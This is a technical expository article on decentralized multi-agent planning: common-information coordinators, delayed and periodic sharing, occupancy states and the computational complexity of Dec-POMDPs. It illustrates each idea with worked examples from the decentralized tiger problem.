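In the tiger problem with sharing one step late, each agent at the third step knows both agents' first sounds and its own second sound, which makes eight possible combinations. The designer must therefore choose among $3^8=6{,}561$ functions per agent, or 43 million pairs. The coordinator compares 81 pairs for each of the four possible combinations of first sounds, or 324 in all.

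The designer also needs a more complicated belief, a distribution over states and entire observation histories. If all agents make the same observations, the coordinator needs only the ordinary POMDP belief over states.

In *Identifying tractable decentralized control problems on the basis of information structure* (2008), Mahajan, Nayyar and Teneketzis introduced an early version of the coordinator, a fictitious agent who sees only what all the agents observe in common. The only earlier general method they knew of for finding suitable beliefs in decentralized problems was Witsenhausen's, which was limited to finite horizons. Their method also covered infinite horizons.

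### The long problem of delayed sharing

The coordinator approach also settled a question about delayed sharing that Witsenhausen raised in 1971. When agents share their data $k$ steps late, the shared data grow without limit, so he looked for a way to summarize them. He asserted without proof that an agent loses nothing by replacing the shared data with the probability distribution of the state $k$ steps ago. This would have been convenient because all the actions that led to that state are already common information, so the distribution does not depend on anyone's policy.

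Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand showed in 1978 that Witsenhausen was right for a one-step delay and wrong for longer delays. With a one-step delay, the agents know all past actions, and their private information consists only of their latest observations. They can compute the probabilities of those observations from the probabilities of the state, without knowing the policies behind the earlier actions. With a two-step delay, an agent does not yet know its partner's latest action when it chooses its own. To infer that action, it needs the partner's policy and the data the partner used.

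Malikopoulos describes their counterexample, which has a two-step delay and three steps. A version with independent random numbers makes the arithmetic simpler. Let $v$ and $w$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent 2 sees only $v$ and chooses a number $a_2$. One step later, agent 1 chooses a number $a_1$. By then, agent 1 sees the sum $v+w$, and the shared memory contains $v$ and $w$ separately, but not yet $a_2$. The team wants to minimize the expected value of

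$$(v+w-a_2-a_1)^2+a_1^2.$$

Agent 1 knows $v$ and agent 2's policy, so it can work out $a_2$. It does best to choose half of $v+w-a_2$, which makes the cost $(v+w-a_2)^2/2$. Agent 2 should therefore choose its best estimate of $v+w$, which is $v$. This leaves $w$, so agent 1 chooses $w/2$ and the expected cost is 1/2.

Under Witsenhausen's assertion, agent 1 could replace $v$ and $w$ with the distribution of the state two steps earlier. That state contains only the sum $v+w$, so agent 1 could no longer work out $a_2$. The team's best strategy would then be $a_2=2v/3$ and $a_1=(v+w)/3$, with an expected cost of 2/3. The common-information belief avoids this loss because it covers agent 2's private information, which includes $a_2$.

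Kurtaran later proposed a different summary, which adds the agents' recent actions to Witsenhausen's distribution. In their 2010 paper *A Structural Result for Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis judged that Kurtaran had proved the result only for the last step. They could neither complete the proof nor find a counterexample. They used the coordinator to prove that the common-information belief is a sufficient summary for a delay of any length.

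*Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures* (2011) also proves that an agent can still use Witsenhausen's distribution if it remembers the prescriptions from the last $k-1$ steps, with the data that have since become common filled in. In the counterexample, agent 2's prescription with $v$ filled in is the number $a_2$, which agent 1 was missing. Older prescriptions no longer matter once the actions they produced are common information. With a one-step delay, there are no prescriptions to remember, and the result reduces to Witsenhausen's.

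The coordinator's solution covers sharing delays of any length, but other approaches do not yet. Telsang and colleagues use static team theory, which studies teams whose actions do not affect what anyone observes. Researchers have applied it successfully to one-step delays, but Telsang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extending it to longer delays was still a challenge, especially because of Varaiya and Walrand's counterexample.

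## When nothing is shared: a planner that receives no observations

In the standard Dec-POMDP, the agents share nothing while they act, so the common information is empty at every step. Throughout execution, the coordinator therefore knows only the model and the prescriptions it has already issued, so it can choose its whole plan in advance.

A prescription now maps each of an agent's possible observation sequences to an action. A joint decision rule $\delta$ consists of one prescription per agent for a single step. In the tiger problem, the coordinator chooses among 9 joint decision rules at the first step, 81 at the second and 6,561 at the third. Their product, 4,782,969, is the number of joint policies for horizon 3, because a sequence of joint decision rules is a joint policy divided into steps.

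*Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2014) classifies the coordinator's problem as a non-observable MDP, a POMDP where the planner receives the same empty observation after every step.

### The occupancy state

The coordinator's belief in this case is the occupancy state $\xi$. It gives the probability of each combination of a hidden state $s$ and the agents' observation sequences $\vec o$, given the joint decision rules used so far:

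$$\xi_t(s,\vec o)=\Pr(s_t=s,\ \vec o_t=\vec o\mid b_0,\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1}).$$

When the coordinator issues the joint decision rule $\delta$, the team's expected reward for that step is

$$R(\xi,\delta)=\sum_{s,\vec o}\xi(s,\vec o)\,R(s,\delta(\vec o)),$$

and the next occupancy state is

$$\xi'(s',(\vec o,o))=\sum_s \xi(s,\vec o)\,T(s'\mid s,\delta(\vec o))\,O(o\mid\delta(\vec o),s').$$

When agents share data, the coordinator's update divides by the probability of the data that have just arrived. Here no data arrive, so the update needs no division, and the current occupancy state and joint decision rule determine the next occupancy state exactly. The hidden state and the observations are still random, but their probabilities evolve deterministically.

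In the tiger problem, the occupancy state starts with two entries of 0.5, one for each position of the tiger. After both agents listen once, it has eight entries:

| | Both heard left | Only agent 1 heard left | Only agent 2 heard left | Both heard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Tiger right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The entry 0.36125 is $0.5\times0.85\times0.85$, 0.06375 is $0.5\times0.85\times0.15$, and 0.01125 is $0.5\times0.15\times0.15$. If either agent opens a door instead, the tiger's position resets, both agents hear noise, and all eight entries are 0.125.

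Each agent can compute its own belief from the table. If agent 1 heard the tiger on the left, it keeps the four entries in the first two columns and divides them by their sum, 0.5. This gives 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, the belief calculated earlier. The coordinator does not know what agent 1 heard, so it keeps all eight entries.

The coordinator finds the expected reward of a joint decision rule by multiplying each entry by the reward the rule earns there and adding the products. If each agent opens the door away from the one sound it has heard, the team earns 20 with probability 0.7225, −50 with probability 0.0225 and −100 with probability 0.255, which averages −12.18. Listening again earns −2 and leads to an occupancy state with 32 entries, the largest of which is $0.36125\times0.7225\approx0.261$. From there, the best joint decision rule earns 9.19 on average. The optimal team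 plan for horizon 3 therefore passes through three occupancy states, with expected rewards of −2, −2 and 9.19.

Each step multiplies the number of joint observation sequences by four, so after $t$ steps the occupancy state has $2\times4^t$ entries.

### The same optimal value

The occupancy states, the joint decision rules, the update and the expected reward together make up a deterministic MDP with a continuum of states. Its Bellman equation is

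$$V_t(\xi)=\max_{\delta}\big[R(\xi,\delta)+V_{t+1}(\xi')\big],\qquad V_h=0.$$

The best value from the initial occupancy state equals the value of the team optimum, and any sequence of joint decision rules that achieves it is itself a team optimum. The journal version of *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2016) proves this by induction from the last step.

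If two past joint policies lead to the same occupancy state, any next joint decision rule earns the same expected reward after either one and leads to the same next occupancy state. Pasts with the same occupancy state therefore have the same best remaining value at the last step and, by backward induction, at every earlier step, so the coordinator can forget the past rules and keep only the occupancy state $\xi$.

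Earlier exact search methods in effect used the whole past joint policy as the state of the planning problem. Two 2013 papers replaced it with a probability distribution. The conference version of *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, used a distribution over states and histories of actions and observations. Oliehoek's *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* showed that for deterministic policies, the histories need to include only the observations.

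Leaving the actions out of the histories lets different past joint policies produce the same distribution, whereas with actions included, every deterministic past joint policy has its own. Without actions, the tiger problem has only two occupancy states after the first step, one if both agents listened and one for the other eight joint actions. Oliehoek counted 20 after the second step, from 729 past joint policies, and 4,520 after the third, from 4,782,969.

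The number 20 is easy to check. Opening either door has the same effect on the tiger, so the outcome of the second step from a given occupancy state depends only on which sounds lead each agent to listen. Each agent may listen after a left sound, a right sound or both, which gives nine combinations for the two agents. If either agent never listens, the tiger's position always resets, which adds a tenth outcome. Each of the two earlier occupancy states therefore leads to ten outcomes, and all 20 are different.

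Other problems have no such savings. In a benchmark where agents fight fires, Oliehoek found that all 729 past joint policies led to different occupancy states after two steps. After three steps, storing the states to count them took more than the two gigabytes of memory available.

### Witsenhausen's standard form

The designer's approach in the 2013 papers is a rediscovery of the "standard form" that Witsenhausen published in 1973. In his version, each action has its own decision-maker, so an agent that acts three times counts as three decision-makers. All random events take place at the start. In the tiger problem, these would be the tiger's first position, the errors in every sound, and the position the tiger would take after each reset. The state at any later time consists of these random events and the actions taken so far.

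The designer chooses the decision-makers' policies one after another, and each policy determines the next probability distribution over the state from the current one. The designer can count all the rewards at the end, because by then the state contains everything that determines them. The occupancy state is a smaller distribution of the same kind, which omits the tiger's past positions and any random events that can no longer affect anything. With it, the designer counts each reward when the team earns it.

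Yüksel (2018), in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control*, points out that Witsenhausen's approach covers any team whose members act in a fixed order. But Witsenhausen had not established that the recursion is well defined when observations and actions are continuous. In a Dec-POMDP with finitely many histories and actions, a best joint decision rule always exists. In the continuous case, rules may come arbitrarily close to the best value without any of them reaching it, and the value function may be too irregular to have an expected value. Yüksel changed the definitions of the state, actions and transitions, and proved that the resulting recursion is well defined.

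Nayyar and Teneketzis (2019), in *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems*, use common knowledge to break a team's problem into smaller ones. They find that when there is no common knowledge, the method only restates the search for a joint policy in sequential form and "appears to have limited value". This fits the firefighting problem, in which the recursion over occupancy states merges no past policies. The main advantage of the occupancy state comes instead from the shape of its value function.

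### Why the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex

Fix everything the agents will do from step $t$ onward. For each state and each joint observation sequence, this gives a number $v(s,\vec o)$, the expected remaining reward from there. The value of the fixed plan is the weighted average

$$\sum_{s,\vec o}\xi(s,\vec o)\,v(s,\vec o),$$

which is linear in $\xi$. The coordinator picks the best of finitely many plans, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex.

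The two-bit problem from before is small enough to show the whole function. Let the two bits have any joint probabilities, not necessarily equal ones. When the agents answer, the occupancy state has four entries that can be positive, one for each pair $(x,y)$. Eight of the 16 joint policies win on every pair except one, and for each pair there are two policies that lose only there. For example, the agents lose only on $(1,1)$ if both always answer 0, and only on $(0,0)$ if agent 1 repeats its bit and agent 2 answers the opposite of its own. The other eight policies win on just one pair, so they are never better. The best plan gives up the least likely pair, and the optimal value is

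$$V(\xi)=1-\min_{x,y}\xi(x,y).$$

This is the largest of four linear functions, $1-\xi(0,0)$, $1-\xi(0,1)$, $1-\xi(1,0)$ and $1-\xi(1,1)$. With equal probabilities, it is 3/4, as before.

Convexity means that mixing two occupancy states never helps the coordinator. The team can always win if either $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$ never occurs and the other three pairs are equally likely. If a hidden coin toss chooses between these two situations, the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each have probability 1/6, and the best score falls to 5/6 because the coordinator must choose one joint decision rule for both situations.

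Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that the value function of a finite-horizon POMDP has the same shape, as Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) recount in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*. They also give a simpler proof for Dec-POMDPs. The property is useful because it lets the coordinator transfer what it learns about one occupancy state to others:

- A plan that the coordinator has evaluated once gives a lower bound on the optimal value at every other occupancy state. In the two-bit problem, "always answer 0" guarantees $1-\xi(1,1)$ whatever the probabilities are.
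- If the coordinator knows the optimal values at two occupancy states, their weighted average is an upper bound on the value at any mixture of the two.
- Similar occupancy states have similar values. At the last step of the tiger problem, rewards range from −101 to 20, so moving 1 percent of the probability from some entries to others changes the best expected reward by at most 1.21.

Past joint policies cannot be compared in these ways, since two policies that differ in one table entry may have very different consequences. The linear pieces also make it possible to adapt POMDP solvers, which narrow the gap between a lower and an upper bound.

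However, the number of linear pieces can be very large. The proof by Dibangoye and colleagues builds one for each combination of a joint decision rule and a piece from the next step. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, this gives 6,561 pieces at the third step, 531,441 at the second, and 4,782,969 at the first, which is one for each joint policy. A solver has to avoid generating most of them.

### Why a deterministic problem is still hard

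To solve a deterministic MDP with a known starting state, the coordinator only has to find the path with the highest total reward. Dynamic programming does this in time proportional to the number of transitions.

In the tiger problem with horizon 3, there is one possible planner state at the first step, two at the second and 20 at the third. The planner has 9, 81 and 6,561 actions to choose from in each state at those respective steps. That makes 131,391 state-action pairs, about 36 times fewer than the number of joint policies. At horizon 5, though, the planner has about $1.9\times10^{15}$ actions in each state at the last step, because each planner action is a function from the agents' histories to their actions.

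Each occupancy state is also large, because the reduction moves all the uncertainty about the tiger and the sounds into its entries. After ten steps it has 2,097,152 entries, and the coordinator may have to go through all of them to evaluate one joint decision rule. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that the space of occupancy states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three agents in the tiger problem, each occupancy state would have $2\times8^t$ entries.

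Applying the same reduction to games between two opponents leads to the same difficulty. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, attribute it to the size of the space the recursion operates on, not to the recursion itself.

Planning can be hard even for a single agent whose belief changes deterministically. An agent with useless sensors is one example, since nothing it observes can alter the probabilities. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best sequence of actions for such an agent is NP-hard, although its belief has only one entry per state.

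The coordinator also needs the complete model to compute the occupancy state. Garrido-Merchán therefore describes the reduction as a planning tool that agents learning the model by trial can use only under further assumptions.

### How the occupancy state differs from a belief

Both the belief in a POMDP and the occupancy state are probability distributions that replace the past, but they differ in what they condition on and in size:

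| | Belief in a POMDP | Occupancy state |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the probabilities of | hidden states | hidden states together with all agents' histories |
| Depends on | the actions and observations that actually occurred | the joint decision rules chosen so far |
| Next value | depends on the next observation | certain once the coordinator picks a rule |
| Entries in the tiger problem after ten steps | 2 | 2,097,152 |
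| Use | guides the agent as it acts | serves the coordinator before the agents act |

The coordinator cannot replace the occupancy state with a distribution over hidden states alone. After both agents have listened twice, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and the best third step earns 9.19. If an agent opened a door at the second step, the tiger is again equally likely to be on either side, but the best third step earns −2. The values differ because the agents' observation sequences are correlated differently with the tiger's position and with each other.

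In some problems, the coordinator needs to track only a distribution over states. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) studies agents whose movements do not affect one another, such as two robots that each see their own position on a grid and try to meet. A robot's past positions give it no information about its partner, so it can act optimally using only its current position. On an 8 × 8 grid, the coordinator then keeps at most 4,096 probabilities, one for each pair of positions, however long the robots have been moving.

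## What private information costs and what common information costs

The coordinator's problem is equivalent to the agents' original problem whether they share everything, something or nothing, but the computation needed to solve it depends heavily on how much they share. An observation that all agents see multiplies the number of situations the coordinator has to plan for. If only one agent sees the observation, that agent's prescription gets longer instead, and the number of possible prescriptions grows exponentially with their length.

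### A single decision

Suppose the agents act once. The common information takes one of $|C|$ values, and agent $i$'s private information takes one of $|P_i|$ values. A prescription for agent $i$ is a list of $|P_i|$ actions, one for each private value, so that agent has $|A_i|^{|P_i|}$ prescriptions. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) puts it this way: the coordinator optimizes over vectors of actions. The number of joint prescriptions is

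$$M=\prod_{i=1}^{n}|A_i|^{|P_i|}.$$

A joint policy contains one joint prescription for each value of $C$, so there are $M^{|C|}$ joint policies. The coordinator can treat each value of $C$ separately, as in the earlier example with a common observation, so it compares only $|C|\times M$ joint prescriptions.

In the two-bit problem, $M$ is 16. With eight values of common information, a brute-force search has to compare $16^8=4{,}294{,}967{,}296$ joint policies, while the coordinator compares $8\times16=128$ joint prescriptions. If both agents see one more bit, $|C|$ rises to 16, which doubles the number of joint prescriptions the coordinator compares to 256 and squares the number of joint policies.

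If each agent instead sees one more private bit, its private information goes from two possible values to four. $M$ rises from 16 to 256, and the coordinator compares 2,048 joint prescriptions. A second extra private bit per agent raises that total to 524,288, and a third raises it to about 34 billion. Three extra common bits would raise it only to 1,024.

The same data can therefore require little or much computation, depending on whether it is common or private. Suppose there are ten random bits and two agents with two actions each. Both agents see some of the bits, and each agent privately sees half of the rest.

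| Bits both agents see | Bits each agent sees alone | Joint prescriptions $M$ | Joint prescriptions the coordinator compares, $\lvert C\rvert\times M$ | Joint policies, $M^{\lvert C\rvert}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4,096 | 3 × 10⁶¹⁶ |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 6 | 2 | 256 | 16,384 | 1 × 10¹⁵⁴ |
| 4 | 3 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 | 1 × 10⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
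| 0 | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

With $k$ common bits and $j$ private bits per agent, the coordinator compares $2^{k}\times2^{2\cdot2^{j}}$ joint prescriptions. This count is exponential in $k$ and doubly exponential in $j$. The number of joint policies moves in the opposite direction from this count, because agents that know less have fewer ways to behave. In the last row, the coordinator has no common information with which to split the problem, so it has to compare every joint policy.

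Adding an agent increases the number of joint prescriptions much less than giving every agent another private bit. Garrido-Merchán considers agents with eight private observations and four actions, so each agent has $4^8=65{,}536$ prescriptions. Two such agents have about $4\times10^9$ joint prescriptions. A third agent multiplies this by 65,536, to about $2.8\times10^{14}$. Giving each of the two agents one more private bit instead squares the two-agent number, to about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

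### Several steps

With two steps, let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the numbers of joint prescriptions at each step, and let $|C_1|$ and $|C_2|$ count the possible values of the common observation that arrives before each decision. There are

$$\big(M_1\,M_2^{|C_2|}\big)^{|C_1|}$$

joint policies, while the coordinator compares

$$|C_1|\,M_1+|C_1|\,|C_2|\,M_1\,M_2$$

joint prescriptions. For the two-step example from before, with $M_1=16$ and $M_2=256$, these formulas give the trillion joint policies and the 16,416 comparisons. The factor $M_1$ in the last term counts the joint prescriptions that the coordinator may have issued at the first step. Nayyar and colleagues leave this factor out of their general formula, although their worked figure includes it.

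If the coordinator has $M$ joint prescriptions at every step and the newly shared data can take $|Z|$ values, each step multiplies the number of situations by at most $M|Z|$. Over $h$ steps the coordinator does at most about $(M|Z|)^h$ comparisons, whereas there are $M^{1+|Z|+\dots+|Z|^{h-1}}$ joint policies. For a fixed $M$, the coordinator's work grows exponentially with the horizon rather than doubly exponentially.

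In many problems the work grows far more slowly than this bound, because the coordinator replaces the record of shared data with its belief $b$, which has $|S|\prod_i|P_i|$ entries however long the record is. Each new private value adds entries to the belief and also adds to every prescription. The number of entries grows linearly with each $|P_i|$, while the number of joint prescriptions grows exponentially.

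The tiger problem with horizon 3 shows both effects. The table shows how many options the coordinator compares when it works backward and merges situations that have the same belief.

| Sharing | Joint policies | Options the coordinator compares | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 81 | 13.02 |
| One step late | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 495 | 8.82 |
| None | 4,782,969 | 131,391 | 5.19 |

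More sharing gives the team more joint policies and a higher reward, and makes planning easier. The first and last rows repeat the earlier counts for a single planner and for the occupancy states.

In the middle row, the coordinator again has 81 joint prescriptions for each belief at every step after the first. If an agent has just opened a door, there is one possible belief at step $t$. If both have just listened, the belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of left and right sounds that are already common and still informative, which takes $2t-3$ values. Step $t$ therefore has $2t-2$ beliefs. The first step adds nine joint actions.

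Longer horizons then cost the coordinator very little:

| Horizon, sharing one step late | Joint policies | Options the coordinator compares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 495 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁴¹ | 981 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶³ | 1,629 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁶⁶'⁷⁶⁶ | 7,299 |

Each additional step adds one of four possible combinations of sounds to the common record, so the number of joint policies grows very quickly. But the belief still has only eight entries, and the coordinator still compares 81 joint prescriptions for each belief.

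### Longer delays

Lengthening the delay, by contrast, makes the number of prescriptions grow doubly exponentially. Suppose the agents in the tiger problem share their data $d$ steps late, so that each agent's last $d$ sounds are private. An agent's own actions again add no new cases, so each agent has $2^d$ private values and $3^{2^d}$ prescriptions.

| Delay $d$ | Private values per agent | Entries in the belief | Joint prescriptions |
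|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 43,046,721 |
| 4 | 16 | 512 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,097,152 | about 10⁹⁷⁷ |

Each additional step of delay quadruples the number of entries in the belief and squares the number of joint prescriptions. A computer checking a billion joint prescriptions per second would need 0.04 seconds for each belief at a delay of three steps, three weeks at four, and about $10^{14}$ years at five. At a delay of ten steps, the belief still fits easily in a computer's memory, but no computer could list the joint prescriptions.

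The number of possible new shared data does not change. Once sharing has started, two more sounds become common at each step, whatever the delay, and they can take four combinations. The coordinator's work for horizon $h$ is therefore at most about

$$\big(4\times3^{2^{d+1}}\big)^{h}.$$

The computation grows exponentially with the horizon and doubly exponentially with the sharing delay. If the delay is at least $h-1$ steps, nothing becomes common before the last decision, and the problem is the plain Dec-POMDP. The computation is then doubly exponential in the horizon because the number of private observations grows with the horizon.

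*A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (Tang, Nayyar and Jain, 2023) gives $3^{14}$, or 4,782,969, joint prescriptions for a one-step delay instead of 81. It treats an agent's latest action as private, along with the sound that followed it, and uses a special symbol for having no data at the start. Each agent therefore has $1+3\times2=7$ private values and $3^7$ prescriptions.

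Most of these prescriptions differ only in the actions they assign to private values that cannot occur. The coordinator knows which prescription it last issued, and the agents have since shared the data they applied it to, so the coordinator can work out each agent's latest action. So after the first step, only two of the seven private values are possible at any given belief. The larger count includes each of the 81 effectively different joint prescriptions 59,049 times.

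A standard POMDP solver does not detect such duplicates, so it treats every joint prescription as a separate action. Tang et al. tried one on a smaller problem in which two devices share a radio channel, with 36 hidden states, four observations and 4,096 joint prescriptions. Setup alone took more than an hour. Setup time grows in proportion to the number of joint prescriptions, so they estimated that it would take at least 194 days for the tiger problem with a one-step delay.

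### What common information still costs

Planning with common information is easier than planning with private information, but it can still be intractable. If the agents share everything immediately, the team still has to solve a POMDP, and finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that the problem remains hard under any sharing rule. They take any POMDP and add a second agent with only one possible action and one possible observation. This agent has no effect on the problem, whatever the two agents share, so solving the team's problem also solves the POMDP.

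They also prove that the amounts of common and private information cannot both be small. Let $C_t$ be the number of values the common information can take at step $t$, and $P_t$ the number of combinations of all agents' private information. Let $O$ and $A$ be the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. If every agent has perfect recall, then

$$C_t\times P_t\ \geq\ (OA)^{t-1}.$$

Each agent remembers all of its own observations and actions, so the common information and everyone's private information together determine the joint history. Different joint histories therefore give different pairs of common and private information. There are at least $(OA)^{t-1}$ joint histories, so there are at least that many pairs.

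In the tiger problem, $O=4$ and $A=9$, so there are $36^2=1{,}296$ joint histories at the third step. With immediate sharing, $C_3=1{,}296$ and $P_3=1$. With sharing one step late, the common information consists of one pair of sounds and two joint actions, so $C_3=4\times81=324$, and the two latest sounds give $P_3=4$. Without sharing, $C_3=1$ and $P_3=1{,}296$. The sharing rule changes the two factors but not their product.

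Separating common from private information matters because the number of possible values of $C_t$ multiplies the coordinator's work, while the number of possible values of the agents' private information appears in the exponent. At the tenth step of the tiger problem with immediate sharing, there are $36^9$ possible records and nine joint actions for each, or about $9\times10^{14}$ record-action pairs, even without merging records that lead to the same belief. Without sharing, there are about $4\times10^{488}$ joint prescriptions, even if the planner leaves actions out of the histories. Sharing reduces the computation from doubly exponential in the horizon to exponential, but not to polynomial. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) likewise describes the common-information approach as reducing computation but still taking exponential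 time.

The lower bound applies only to agents with perfect recall. Agents that forget data can have few possible values of both common and private information, but they may get less reward. The bound also counts possible common records, and many records can lead to the same belief. In the version of the tiger problem where agents share information one step late, there are 419,904 possible common records at the fifth step but only eight common-information beliefs. An algorithm that works with beliefs can therefore do much better than the bound suggests, though in other problems every record may lead to a different belief.

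How much computation private information requires also depends on the goal. Liu and Zhang give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the largest $C_t$ and only polynomial in the largest $P_t$, provided that the common-information belief does not depend on past policies. For a team, it is only guaranteed to find an approximate person-by-person optimum. To find a team optimum, the algorithm would have to pick the best joint prescription at each step, which Liu and Zhang prove is NP-hard even for two agents. The value of a joint prescription is linear in each agent's prescription separately, but the prescriptions have to be chosen together, which some researchers regard as the real obstacle.

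### Private information that does not matter

A problem can be much easier than its number of private values suggests. Suppose each agent in the tiger problem also sees a lamp that turns red or green at random at every step, independently of everything else. With a one-step delay in sharing, each agent has four private values instead of two, and the number of joint prescriptions rises from 81 to 6,561, but the best expected reward for horizon 3 is still 8.82.

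The lamps don't improve the best achievable value, because any joint policy that uses their colors behaves like a randomized policy, and no randomized policy beats the best deterministic one. The planner can therefore drop the colors from the private information before it counts prescriptions.

An agent can ignore private data only if the data don't help with any prediction it might need, including predictions about its partner. Suppose agent 1's lamp turns red whenever agent 2 hears the tiger on the left. Agent 1 learns from the color both something about the tiger and which entry of agent 2's prescription will apply. Even if agent 1 could see the tiger, it might still need the color to avoid opening a different door from its partner. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) gives conditions under which agents can compress their private information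 without losing reward.

So the relevant quantity is the number of private values left after the planner removes whatever cannot affect the reward or any useful prediction.

### How much private information the hardness requires

Suppose that, at every step, the number of relevant private values per agent is at most polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Suppose also, as in the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues, that the number of agents is fixed and the horizon is smaller than the number of states. A joint prescription is then a polynomially long list of actions. There may still be exponentially many joint prescriptions, but the coordinator can go through them one at a time without storing them all.

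An algorithm can explore the possible futures one branch at a time, as a single planner does for a POMDP. Each belief on the branch has only polynomially many entries, so the planning problem is in PSPACE and can be solved in exponential time.

Any fixed delay $d$ satisfies this condition, because each agent's private information then takes at most $(|A_i||\Omega_i|)^d$ values. With a one-step delay, the problem is not NEXP-hard unless PSPACE = NEXP.

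Liu and Zhang show that finding a team optimum for two agents is NP-hard even with a one-step delay. The agents have shared nothing at the first decision, so the one-step team problem, such as the card problem that encodes maximum cut, is a special case. The result holds even if the agents' observations together reveal the state exactly. The difficulty here comes from the number of observations an agent might receive. With 20 possible observations and three actions, two agents have $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, joint prescriptions for a single decision.

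Unless PSPACE equals NEXP, a problem can be NEXP-hard only if the agents can have more than polynomially many relevant private values. The tiling construction meets this condition by giving the agents private addresses. On the 1,024 × 1,024 board, an agent that has to name a tile has seen one of $2^{20}$ addresses and one of 40 combinations of a position and a value for its partner's remembered bit, so it has about 42 million possible private values. With three tile types, the number of ways to assign a tile to each private value has about 20 million digits.

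Private information therefore drives the double exponential in this sense. For a fixed number of agents with perfect recall, exact planning takes at most exponential time if the number of relevant private values stays polynomial. If that number grows exponentially with the horizon, a coordinator that has to compare every joint prescription does doubly exponential work. This is an upper bound, because nobody has proved that every algorithm must go through all the prescriptions. Sharing more data shortens the prescriptions, but in the worst case the common record still makes planning time exponential in the horizon.

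## Information structures that keep private information small

If the number of agents is fixed and the horizon is smaller than the number of states, exact planning takes at most exponential time when each agent has only polynomially many private values that matter. Some information structures guarantee that the number of values is this small because the agents share their data often enough, others because the agents can forget most of what they have seen without losing reward. All of these structures restrict either how the agents communicate or how the environment responds to them.

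### Sharing on a schedule

Under a fixed delay of $d$ steps, an agent's private information consists of its own data from the last $d$ steps, so it stops growing. In general it does not get any smaller. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I*, looked for private data that agents can discard under several information structures, and for delayed sharing they found none without further assumptions about the environment. The delay can also reduce the best expected reward. In the tiger problem with horizon 3, a two-step delay lowers it to 5.19, the same as with no sharing, because no sound becomes common information before the last decision.

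Under periodic sharing, agents exchange all their data every $k$ steps and nothing in between. Their private information grows until the next exchange, when it all becomes common. Suppose the agents in the tiger problem share the sounds they have heard just before every fourth decision. Right after an exchange, a prescription is just an action, so the coordinator compares nine joint prescriptions for each belief. Over the next three steps the number rises to 81, then 6,561, then 43,046,721, and at the next exchange it drops back to nine.

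At each exchange, the coordinator's belief reduces to a distribution over the tiger's position. The coordinator can therefore cut a long horizon into blocks of four steps. For each belief that may arise at an exchange, it solves a decentralized problem with horizon 4, using the value of the belief at the next exchange as a final reward. With no sharing, the agents have about $4\times10^{3907}$ joint policies for horizon 12, while one block has about $2\times10^{14}$. The drawback is that an agent may have to wait three steps to learn what its partner heard.

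With control sharing, the agents see each other's past actions immediately but never share observations. Each agent then knows whether its partner has opened a door and reset the tiger. Private sounds still accumulate, so after ten of them an agent has 1,024 possible private histories, as many as with no sharing. The best expected reward for horizon 3 also stays at 5.19. An agent could use its second action to signal what it heard first, but its only alternative to listening is to open a door, which would lose the team more reward than the information would gain.

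### When an agent can forget its past

Control sharing helps far more when each agent has its own subsystem. Suppose the state consists of one local state per agent, the initial local states are independent, and each agent sees its own exactly. Suppose also that an agent's next local state depends on its current one, all agents' actions and independent noise. The agents can then drop their earlier local states without losing reward, because the subsystems influence each other only through the actions, which every agent sees. Given the shared record of actions, agent 1's earlier local states provide no information about agent 2's local states, and they affect agent 1's future only through its current local state.

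In Mahajan and Mannan's example, two devices share a channel and see each other's past transmissions. Suppose a packet arrives at an empty device with probability 0.3 at each step. After ten steps there are up to 1,024 patterns of arrivals, but a device needs to know only whether it holds a packet now. The coordinator has two useful prescriptions for each device, "send if you hold a packet" and "wait", so it chooses among four pairs. Its belief consists of two numbers, the probability for each device that it holds a packet. While an initially empty device waits for three steps, this probability rises from 0.3 to 0.51 and then to 0.657. If the coordinator then prescribes sending and the channel stays silent, everyone knows the device was empty, and the probability returns to 0.3 after the next possible arrival.

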